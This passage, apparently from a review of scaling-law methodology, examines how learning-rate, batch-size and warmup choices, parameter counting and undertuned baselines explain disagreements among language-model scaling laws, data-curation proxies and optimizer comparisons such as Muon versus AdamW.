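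Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it on paper. They estimated the compute each run would have needed with a very small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit),

where B is the batch size used and B_crit is the critical batch size at the loss reached. By their fit, B_crit is about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 and 1.07 million at a loss of 3. The correction divides the compute of the poorer run by 6.6 and that of the better run by only 1.5. Spreading the budgets apart in this way lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

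Porian and colleagues instead tuned learning rate, batch size and β2 in 642 runs on models of up to 221 million parameters, training each for 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted power laws in model size to the best learning rates and batch sizes for models of up to 108 million parameters. The resulting learning rate falls roughly as N^−0.33, from 0.013 at 5 million parameters to 0.0024 at 901 million, while the batch size rises roughly as N^0.67, from 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens to 640. They set β2 to 0.99 for models below about 200 million parameters and 0.95 above. When they analysed only the runs with β2 at 0.95, the best batch size stopped decreasing with model size among the smallest models, breaking the trend.

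Under these rules, the original recipe's learning rate of 0.003 is the tuned value for a model with 455 million parameters, and its batch size of 256 sequences is the tuned value for one with 220 million. Both model sizes are near the top of the range, so the recipe was worst for the small models.

The tuned runs used a constant learning rate, so they should be compared with the exponent of 0.602 obtained after fixing the warmup, also without decay. By that comparison, tuning lowered the exponent by 0.105 on RefinedWeb, almost exactly as much as fixing the warmup did. The accounting error explains 0.129 of the total change of 0.338, and the two tuning errors explain the other 0.209.

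The share attributed to each correction can depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Porian and colleagues provide a partial check. They also ran the tuned settings with the long warmup restored and the head left uncounted, and got an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted 0.73. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by 0.118 when the other errors were present and by 0.105 when they were absent. This also explains the adjusted law, because Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size on paper worked about as well as retuning but left the other two errors in place.

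The match to Kaplan and colleagues' recipe is imperfect on one point, the learning rate. They lowered it as models grew, using a rule of thumb that gives a model with a million parameters about four times the rate of one with a billion, while the tuned rule gives it about ten times the rate. They also acknowledged that a short run might tolerate a higher rate than one trained close to convergence, and that they had not tried this. Nobody can check how much their learning rates affected the original fit because their raw data is not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. As a substitute, that paper uses 238 loss readings from the runs in which Porian and colleagues kept the long warmup and long decay.

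### The effect on loss, and a check at a larger budget

Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nat at the smallest budgets, but made little difference at the largest. The benefit of decay instead grew with compute, and decay also appeared to make the loss fall faster. So the final experiment gives the right allocation exponent, but its loss does not reach the tuned frontier.

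Porian and colleagues also found that their first and last curves of loss against compute nearly coincide. In the reproduction, the long warmup and large batch make the loss too high, while leaving the head out of the compute count makes the compute too low, and the two errors almost cancel. A plausible curve of loss against compute is therefore weak evidence that the compute allocation is right.

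As a test, they trained a single model of 901 million parameters with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times their largest budget, using the settings their rules prescribed. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. They then tried 12 other combinations of learning rate and batch size at that scale, and none gave a lower loss. At the prescribed batch size, using a quarter of the prescribed learning rate raised the loss by 0.019, and using four times the prescribed rate raised it by 0.048.

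The tuned law, extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The extrapolation spans a factor of about 23,000 in compute, so such close agreement is partly luck.

### What the reproduction leaves open

Porian and colleagues ran their experiments at about the same scale as Kaplan and colleagues, well below that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They point out that larger runs may reduce all these errors without any correction, because the head becomes a negligible share of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and sensitivity to the settings declines. Their study also covers only pretraining loss, an indirect measure of what a model can do.

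The tuning could also be circular, because Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio. If those settings work better near that ratio than elsewhere, they pull each IsoFLOP minimum toward it and bias the exponent toward 0.5, the value that a constant ratio implies. To estimate this bias, Porian and colleagues used intermediate losses from the sweep to infer what ideal settings would have achieved at other ratios. The adjustment changed the exponent by less than 0.032 and moved it further from Kaplan and colleagues' value. The estimate covers only the eight smallest budgets, but settings matter most there. The settings also transferred to OpenWebText2, where they had done no tuning.

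The tuning took 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP, more compute than one of the fixed-schedule scaling experiments that used the tuned settings. In hindsight, they judged that tuning only models of up to 57 million parameters and using a simple rule for β2 would have given similar settings with 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the compute.

### Pearce and Song's shorter explanation

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived most of the gap from information in the two original papers. They argue that the primary cause is counting only non-embedding parameters in models small enough for the embedding parameters to matter.

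Their argument starts from the shapes of the models. If depth and width grow in proportion, the non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding parameters grow only in proportion to it. Writing N for the non-embedding count,

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3).

Fitting this expression to the models Hoffmann and colleagues list gives ω of about 47,500. With that value, embeddings make up 83% of the parameters in a model with one million non-embedding parameters, but about 3% in a model with 1.6 billion. Pearce and Song put the expression into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, set compute to 6ND with N counting only non-embedding parameters, and solved for the N that gives the lowest loss.

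The relation between compute and optimal model size is no longer a power law, so its local exponent changes with model size. With constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the exponent is about 0.98 at 2 million non-embedding parameters, 0.85 at 10 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion. Simulated training curves for 20 models from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters imitate Kaplan and colleagues' study. A single power law fitted to the results has an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants.

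The same steps account for much of the disagreement about loss. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula makes reducible loss fall as about C^−0.155, or C^−0.178 with the refitted constants. When Pearce and Song followed Kaplan and colleagues in how they counted compute and fitted loss without a floor term, their simulated curves fell as C^−0.066 to C^−0.069.

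They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. The exponent was 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 with non-embedding parameters. Changing the training method, with total parameters throughout, had smaller effects:

| Learning rate | Exponent |
|---|---|
| One rate for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best rate for each model, one cosine run | 0.46 |
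| Best rate for each model, cosine runs at six budgets | 0.49 |

Both accounts find that leaving out the vocabulary layer is the largest single cause, that using the same learning rate for all sizes raises the exponent, and that matched decay is unnecessary. They appear to conflict partly because they explain different numbers. Pearce and Song try to explain 0.73, which already includes the batch-size correction, while Porian and colleagues start from the unadjusted 0.88 and so have more to explain.

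Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about the role of warmup. Pearce and Song get an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 from parameter counting alone, which leaves no gap for a long warmup to explain. Porian and colleagues needed both the counting error and the long warmup to reach 0.717. Pearce and Song's simulation may overstate the effect of counting, because it extends Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to models with under a thousand parameters, while the smallest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained had about 44 million. Porian and colleagues don't report an experiment that leaves the head uncounted but uses tuned settings and a short warmup. Such an experiment would isolate the effect of the counting error at Kaplan and colleagues' scale.

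Later work lends some support to each side. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, found that excluding embedding parameters changed the fitted law substantially. Lourie and colleagues concluded in 2026 that tuning affects the quality of a law fitted to small models more than any other choice, including how parameters are counted.

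## Random searches: how much tuning small models need

Porian and colleagues used hundreds of tuning runs to correct their scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues measured how many settings a researcher has to try before a scaling law appears. They found usable laws in models with only 4 million parameters (many researchers had assumed a lower limit of about 100 million), but they had to try hundreds of configurations at each size.

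### From 4 configurations to 256

Lourie and colleagues trained Llama-style models at seven sizes, each about twice the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each size they ran a random search, which draws every setting independently from a fixed range and keeps the best result. The search covered learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warmup length, AdamW's two averaging constants and a constant in the model's encoding of word positions. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at 67 million and at 134 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million. Each run lasted 32 tokens per parameter. They branched off a short decay phase from eight points in every run to get losses for eight token budgets.

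They fitted the standard formula to the best losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used the 67- and 134-million-parameter models to choose between methods, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. They then repeated the fit with smaller searches and scored each fit against the best results of the full search.

| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
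| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

With the full search, the mean squared error at 268 million parameters was 0.00002, or a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. This unit measures loss with base-2 logarithms and divides by characters instead of tokens, so it does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. The figure of 256 is for a search that starts with almost no knowledge of good settings and tries learning rates from 10^-5 to 10^-1, so someone who starts near good settings should need fewer.

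Other choices had more effect on how precise the law was than on whether it held. Picking the best configuration for each pair of model size and token count, instead of the best single run at each size, halved the mean squared error on the test models. Decaying the learning rate reduced it by 98%, but decay also changes the losses being predicted, so some of the gain may come from those losses being more regular. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, decay barely changed the allocation exponent, but a fit can get that exponent right and still predict the wrong loss.

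The same distinction explains most of the apparent disagreement about how to count parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting, with and without the embedding, the output layer and the cost of attention, and each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with the large shift that Pearce and Song found in the allocation exponent. A loss formula can still predict loss well under a different count if its constants change to compensate. But the recommended model size does change, because the count defines both the model size and the compute in that calculation.

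### Why small models are harder to tune

At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random draws therefore have a 28% chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. The smaller size needs sixteen draws to reach 73%.

The search also has fewer effective dimensions than there are settings to tune. In a 2025 study of loss surfaces, Lourie and colleagues defined the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, as the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward from its minimum. The loss is flat in the other directions, for instance because a change in one setting cancels a change in another.

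Along each curved direction, the settings with a loss within g of the best lie within a distance proportional to √g of the minimum. The share of the search space that they fill is therefore proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of M random runs typically falls where this share is about 1/M, so its gap from the best attainable loss shrinks as

g ∝ M^(−2/γ).

Quadrupling the number of runs cuts the gap to a quarter when γ is 2, and to a sixteenth when γ is 1. If the surfaces are otherwise alike, 100 runs at γ = 2 leave the same gap as about 14 runs at γ = 1 or 858 at γ = 3.

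Lourie and colleagues estimated that γ falls from about two in the smallest models to one in the larger ones, and that the amount of training data affects it much less. Their fits did not allow values below one, so an estimate of one may just reflect that limit. They also warn that a different parameterization, such as μP, might change the pattern.

Combining these values of γ with the shares of 7.9% and 28.1% gives a rough expected gap, in bits per character, between the best run and the best attainable loss:

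| Runs | 4 million parameters (γ = 2) | 134 million parameters (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| 16 | 0.074 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |

At 4 million parameters, the gap shrinks to the size of the law's forecast error only at about 256 runs, which matches the experiment. At 134 million, about 22 runs would be enough. The calculation ignores random variation between runs with the same settings. The 0.25 is only a rough estimate, because at that size the quadratic shape holds only for gaps up to about 0.1.

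Equal tuning effort at every size therefore leaves the smallest models furthest above the tuned frontier. A scaling law fitted to these runs will tend to be too steep, as it would if the researchers had tuned a single recipe on the largest models and used it at every size.

Part of the rise from 7.9% to 28.1% may come from using a fixed gap, because 0.1 bits becomes a larger fraction of the reducible loss as models improve. Lourie and colleagues also tried to model the penalty for poor settings as a percentage of the reducible loss. When they held both the best settings and the curvature constant across sizes, the mean squared error at 268 million parameters was 0.0100. Letting the best settings change with scale lowered the error to 0.0066, while letting only the curvature change raised it to 0.0108. The ranking of these penalty models depended on details of the fitting, and none was nearly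 as accurate as the scaling law itself, so Lourie and colleagues recommend tuning each size independently.

The earlier paper *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite trend, with sensitivity to the learning rate increasing with model size. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the excess loss over seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, counting a failed run as no better than an untrained model. This average depends heavily on the losses at rates that are far too high, while Lourie and colleagues counted configurations close to the best. Wortsman and colleagues also trained every size for the same number of steps, so their larger models saw fewer tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity falls sharply only when parameters and data grow together.

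Both results can hold if larger models have a wider range of good settings but are harmed more by very bad ones. A shift in the best learning rate cannot explain the whole increase in sensitivity that Wortsman and colleagues saw, because a simplified version of μP kept the best learning rate stable in their tests without reducing the sensitivity.

### Dividing a tuning budget among sizes

Small models take less compute to train and are harder to tune, so they should get more of the tuning runs. How many more depends on how strongly an error at each size affects the forecast. When a straight line is fitted to the logarithms of scale and loss, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. The weight of point j is its leverage, h_j, which is largest at the ends of the range.

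Lourie and colleagues minimize the total tuning error that reaches the forecast,

Σ |h_j| A_j M_j^(−2/γ_j),

where M_j is the number of runs at size j and A_j sets the scale of the tuning error there. If a run at size j costs c_j, the best number of runs for a fixed total cost is

M_j = [2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j λ c_j)]^(γ_j/(γ_j+2)),

with λ chosen to use up the budget. Their example has four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest. Suppose each run costs four times as much as one at the size below, as it does when parameters and data both double. Suppose also that γ is 2 for the lower two sizes and 1 for the upper two, with the same spread of losses at each. A budget that would pay for 18 runs at every size should then go roughly as follows:

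| Size | Cost per run | Leverage | Runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | −0.5 | 181 | 12% |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 1 | under 1% |
| Third | 16 | 0.5 | 20 | 21% |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 16 | 67% |

This split cuts the error bound to about a third of what 18 runs at each size would give. Most of the runs are on the smallest models, although the largest still use most of the compute. With 4.5 times the budget, the smallest size's share of compute would rise to 21%, because extra runs reduce the error more slowly where γ is 2.

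Small-model errors also matter more in longer forecasts. When the target is five steps beyond the range, at about 1,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run, the leverage is −1.7 at the smallest size and 2.2 at the largest. If poor tuning raised the smallest model's loss by 1%, the forecast would fall by about 1.7%.

Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this allocation. It assumes that the researcher knows γ at each size and that the loss floor does not have to be fitted. It also leaves only one run at the second size. This saves compute, but the researcher can no longer check whether the line is straight, because that requires a well-tuned point in the middle of the range.

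Other methods use the results so far to decide where to spend compute next. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) picks each new run by its expected benefit to the forecast relative to the compute it needs. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, search over model size, tokens and settings together. They fit a statistical model to the completed runs and use it to choose the next one from a range of budgets that grows step by step. They then use the model's predictions to fill in the untried combinations.

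Jha and colleagues replayed existing grids of experiments and recovered nearly the same law as the full grid with 10 to 100 times less compute. For budgets of 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP, their loss forecasts differed from the full-grid forecasts by 1.1% to 1.6% on average when they used 1% of the grid's compute, and by less than 0.4% when they used 5%. Near the loss floor, even a 1.6% error in loss can correspond to more than a doubling of compute. If the grid misses the best settings for small models, the law recovered from it will also be distorted.

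### Loss floors, and where to put the normalization layers

Thorough tuning does not make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of the loss floor differed widely. At large enough scales, the terms for model size and data nearly vanish, so a researcher who extrapolates that far to compare two architectures is mostly comparing poor estimates of their loss floors.

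Lourie and colleagues' test case was where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These layers keep internal values at a steady scale. The original design placed them after each block's output is added back to its input (post-norm), and later designs moved them to the start of the block (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues tried to reach the same answer with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using as much compute in total as between four and five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

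The random search covered 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so its search covered 511 configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. Good post-norm settings were still rarer, and even at the largest size many configurations clustered around a worse loss. Pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had similar accuracy on downstream tasks, so comparing the designs by loss was reasonable.

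Pre-norm scaled better over the range Lourie and colleagues tested. Beyond that range, post-norm appeared to win eventually if each design had its own fitted floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one. They favour pre-norm because its advantage appears where the scaling laws are most reliable and because it is easier to tune. The measured gap at 134 million parameters may still be too large, since post-norm needed more tuning but got no more runs there. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so the case is a weaker test than an open question would be.

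### Rankings of training data that flip with the learning rate

Developers also use small models, called proxies, to choose training data. They train the same small model on each dataset and pick the dataset that gives the best result. Different datasets have different best settings, so using identical settings for all of them can make the comparison unfair.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM, a large web dataset, with a version from which they had removed additional repetitive text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar learning rates, both near the best. DCLM gave lower validation loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the ranking reversed at the slightly higher one.

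They explain the reversal with a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data, H the curvature of the validation loss and η the learning rate, one step changes the validation loss by about

−η g_val·g + ½η² gᵀHg.

The first term measures how well training on the data moves the model toward lower validation loss. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. One dataset can have a better first term than another and still give a higher validation loss at a higher learning rate, because its second term is worse.

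In a larger test, Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters. They compared the rankings with those from a 774-million-parameter model whose learning rate, batch size and weight decay they had tuned separately for each dataset. With standard proxy learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, and choosing from the proxy's top few datasets could raise validation loss by more than 0.25. With proxy learning rates below 10^-4, the correlation rose above 0.92. They recommend rates of about 10^-5 to 10^-6, which are far too low for training a good model but make the second term negligible.

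This remedy is nearly the reverse of an extensive search. A scaling law has to predict the loss itself, so its pilot runs must be close to the tuned frontier. Badly trained proxies can still rank datasets correctly if the low learning rate raises the loss about equally for every dataset. Wang and colleagues prove that this works for a simple class of wide models, and their experiments with language models stop at a billion parameters and a single pass through the data.

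A proxy's training settings, as well as its size, can thus cause a poor correlation with the target. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, found a rank correlation of only 0.73 between models of 1 million and 1 billion parameters. It rejected the smaller models as unreliable and used 30-million-parameter proxies instead. Wang and colleagues' proxies were at least 70 times as large as the rejected models, yet at standard learning rates they did little better.

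## Optimizer comparisons that disagree about gains at scale

Tuning also affects which optimizer looks best. Several new optimizers reportedly train language models with about half the compute AdamW needs, but researchers who tested them at several model sizes disagree about whether the advantage lasts as models grow. Their experiments differ most in the method used to choose hyperparameters for larger models and longer runs.

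### How matrix-based optimizers work

AdamW rescales each parameter's update separately, but most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. The gradient of a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions, each involving many parameters, and weak in the rest. Matrix-based optimizers rescale the update along these directions instead of rescaling it for each parameter.

Muon is the simplest of them. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix G. This average factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon updates the parameters by roughly UVᵀ, so they move as far along weak directions as along strong ones. Five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate UVᵀ well enough. AdamW usually still handles the embedding table and the output layer. Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and multiplies G by inverse powers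 of both. If those averages cover only the current step, the result is again UVᵀ. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinate system that Shampoo's averages define.

Researchers measure the advantage in two ways. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, calculate how many times more tokens AdamW needs to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. Qiu and colleagues scale model and data together and calculate the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. The two measures give similar results near the compute-optimal allocation, where extra tokens and extra parameters help about equally. Neither includes the optimizer's overhead, which a good implementation can keep below 10%.

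### How a weak baseline can produce a twofold gain

Liu, Su and colleagues, from the team behind the Kimi models, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. The advantage was steady from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Tuning AdamW alone can also give a speedup of up to 2×. Wen and colleagues found this by changing only the learning rate in a recipe derived from GPT-3, which several papers had used as the AdamW baseline for models of about 100 million parameters. The speedup was as large as many of those papers claimed for their new optimizers. The recipe's peak learning rate was 0.0006, while the best AdamW rate for a 130-million-parameter model in Wen and colleagues' own setup was 0.008, about 13 times as high.

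Wen and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Muon result. Liu and colleagues used AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues found that the best rate was 0.002 at 1.2 billion parameters and higher for smaller models. An undertuned baseline could explain the size of the 2× gain, but it does not easily explain why the gain stayed steady across model sizes. If the same best rates applied to Liu and colleagues' models, their baseline would have been furthest from its best setting at the smallest size, and the apparent gain would have shrunk as models grew. However, Liu and colleagues used different data and batch sizes, and they may also have undertuned Muon.

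Some of Liu and colleagues' comparisons also used models whose learning rate had not fully decayed. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays, so the optimizer that is ahead partway through may end up behind. Changing one setting, such as weight decay, can also make the loss fall faster early in training but level off at a higher value. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

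Using the same settings for every optimizer does not make a comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. Lion, which uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. In one test of a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated most of its lead over MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise.

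### What each study tuned

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW. For each one, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped that much. They tuned every setting this way at six combinations of model size and training length. At six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they relied mainly on power laws fitted to these twelve results.

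Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with a partly different set of optimizers. They tuned each model size on runs near the Chinchilla length and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. Qiu and colleagues tuned extensively at one size, 190 million parameters, and used theoretical scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models.

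| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | About 5 to 270 (11 to 68 at the largest size) | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | Tuned, at least 0.4 million | 16,000 to 2 million | 0.13 million |
| Main extrapolation of settings | To 1.2 billion parameters | To longer runs | To every larger model |
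| Gain of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW | Falls from 1.4× to 1.1× | Fades for SOAP, holds for Muon with weight decay | Stays near 1.4× |

### Whether Muon's gain fades with model size

Wen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues disagree most sharply, although they used similar architectures and nearly the same range of model sizes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gain faded in earlier studies because researchers lacked a reliable way to choose settings for the larger models. In their own experiments, scaling Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works for AdamW cut Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters from about 1.4× to below 1.1×. Keeping both settings constant also made the gain disappear quickly as models grew.

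The pattern of decline in Wen and colleagues' results is consistent with this. The speedup peaked at about 1.4× for 130 million parameters and was about 1.3× for 300 and 520 million, sizes at which they had tuned Muon directly. It dropped more at 1.2 billion, where they had extrapolated Muon's settings. They tested the extrapolation at that size with a full sweep for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they did not run a full sweep for Muon.

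The table below gives their losses at 1.2 billion parameters. The last column is an estimate of how many tokens AdamW would need to match Muon, using their method of fitting a power law with a floor to AdamW's four losses.

| Training tokens | AdamW | Muon | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | 2.905 | 2.886 | 1.2× |
| 48 billion | 2.836 | 2.827 | 1.1× |
| 97 billion | 2.787 | 2.780 | 1.1× |
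| 193 billion | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.1× |

Only the first row uses Qiu and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so the like-for-like disagreement is between speedups of about 1.2× and 1.4×. For a 1.4× speedup, Muon's loss would have had to be about 2.869, which is 0.017 lower than the better of the two Muon runs at that length.

The two Muon runs tried learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008, both with a weight decay of 0.1. The 20 AdamW runs covered eight settings. Raising AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered its loss from 2.916 to 2.905. If AdamW had stayed at 0.1, as Muon did, Muon's speedup would have appeared to be 1.3×. If tuning weight decay lowered Muon's loss by as much as it lowered AdamW's, that would close about two thirds of the gap to 1.4×.

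Weight decay is also a likely problem under Qiu and colleagues' rules. They found that the product of learning rate and weight decay should fall in inverse proportion to the model's width. AdamW's weight decay can stay about constant because its best learning rate already falls that way, but Muon's has to fall because its best learning rate for the main layers hardly changes with width. Wen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon in their longest run at 130 million parameters and in most of their runs at 1.2 billion, although the larger model is three times as wide. If 0.1 was right for the small model, the rule would give a weight decay of about 0.03 for the large one.

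In Wen and colleagues' smaller experiments, Muon's learning rate was the only setting that clearly needed to change with scale, which gave them a reason to leave the others alone. But they counted a setting as stable if a single value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best in all of those experiments. That tolerance is larger than the difference in loss between AdamW and Muon at 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, which was 0.004.

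SOAP's decline is harder to interpret. At 1.2 billion parameters, it was run only once at each training length. It also stored its running average of gradients at lower precision, which Wen and colleagues say may have slightly hurt its performance. Its loss was 0.035 worse than AdamW's at 24 billion tokens but 0.007 better at 48 billion. A single poor run explains this jump better than a gradual loss of efficiency with scale does.

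Qiu and colleagues' evidence also has gaps. When they doubled or halved the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models, no change improved the loss for any of the four optimizers. But they used one small batch size throughout, which they expect understates the gains because matrix-based optimizers benefit more from large batches. They also used 20 tokens per parameter, which is further from the best ratio they found for Muon (7.4) than from the best for Adam (9.6). Neither choice obviously favours Muon. More seriously, they did not test the long runs in which Wen and colleagues measured the smallest gains.

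Wen and colleagues do not report a weight-decay sweep for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, which would test this explanation most directly. Undertuning therefore remains a plausible explanation for much of the decline, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

Other work confirms that optimizers need different rules for scaling the learning rate, though the difference can be modest. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the best learning rate scaled as parameter count to the power −0.52 for AdamW and −0.42 for Muon. Using AdamW's exponent for Muon would make the rate about 20% too low after a tenfold increase in model size, and about 50% too low after a thousandfold increase.

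### Longer runs and different rankings

Qiu and colleagues cite Semenov and colleagues as further evidence that the gains of matrix-based optimizers shrink with scale. The results support this for SOAP and for the original Muon, which applies no weight decay to the main matrices. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length but fell behind in longer ones. But a version of Muon with weight decay on all parameters performed consistently at every size.

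SOAP's decline in longer runs may come partly from keeping settings tuned on shorter ones. Semenov and colleagues tested this with a 124-million-parameter model, tuning first on 2.1 billion tokens and then again on 16.8 billion. The original learning rate still worked well for most optimizers, but SOAP and Muon with weight decay did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried. Retuning brought both closer to the leading optimizer, so the old settings had put these matrix-based methods at a disadvantage in long runs. Semenov and colleagues did not report a similar retuning of the 720-million-parameter model for its longest run.

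The leading optimizer, AdEMAMix, adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. At 720 million parameters it came first and MARS second, both well ahead of the matrix-based methods. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but they ranked MARS below Muon. They attribute the difference mainly to batch size, arguing that MARS has an advantage with small batches because it averages out noise. Semenov and colleagues' results contradict this, since MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones.

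Wen and colleagues' other explanation, that the two studies set learning rates differently for the larger models, is more convincing. They used rates of 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million parameters, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their larger models. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate rate for the embedding layers when using Muon.

Semenov and colleagues also showed that settings inherited from earlier work can decide which optimizer ranks higher. The paper that introduced SOAP used a small weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, and an extra penalty term in the loss. When Semenov and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, and dropped the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP at 583 million parameters. Restoring the original settings could reverse the order.

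### Whether optimizers change the exponent

If two optimizers follow power laws in compute with exponents α_old and α_new, the compute-equivalent gain changes as

gain ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the two optimizers have equal scaling exponents, the new one saves the same fraction of compute at every budget. If the exponents differ, the gain grows or shrinks without limit as compute increases. The disputed difference in exponents is small. If Muon's gain over AdamW fell from 1.4× at 130 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion, over an 85-fold increase in compute, Muon's exponent would be about 5% below AdamW's, or 0.047 against 0.050.

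*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. At one target loss, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and the modified version 2.01 times less. The similar exponents favour a constant gain, but the fit had no loss floor, and agreement to two decimal places is too coarse to rule out a gain that grows with scale. An exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.050 would double the gain over a thousandfold increase in compute.

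Fitting a full scaling law to each optimizer separately is even less reliable. Wen and colleagues did this with AdamW and Muon and predicted that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted deficit is only about 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). It also depends on a higher fitted floor for Muon, 1.81 against 1.73 for AdamW. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found the opposite order, 1.90 for Muon and 2.11 for AdamW, so the two studies' fits predict different winners when extrapolated far enough.

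Volkova and colleagues refitted their laws with one run left out at a time and found that the constants and exponents shifted together while the predicted losses barely changed. Comparing the fitted exponents of two optimizers is therefore unsafe. Their alternative takes the exponents and floor from AdamW and gives each other optimizer two multipliers:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

An optimizer with ρ_D = 1.3 behaves as if it had 30% more data, and ρ_N works the same way for model size. At the best allocation, the compute-equivalent gain is ρ_N × ρ_D at every budget. The formula assumes this constant gain, so it cannot show that the gain is constant. The formula extrapolated much better than the separate fits, which somewhat supports shared exponents, although fewer free constants would help in any case. Volkova and colleagues also retuned only the learning rate at each size and took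 the other settings from their 50-million-parameter model.

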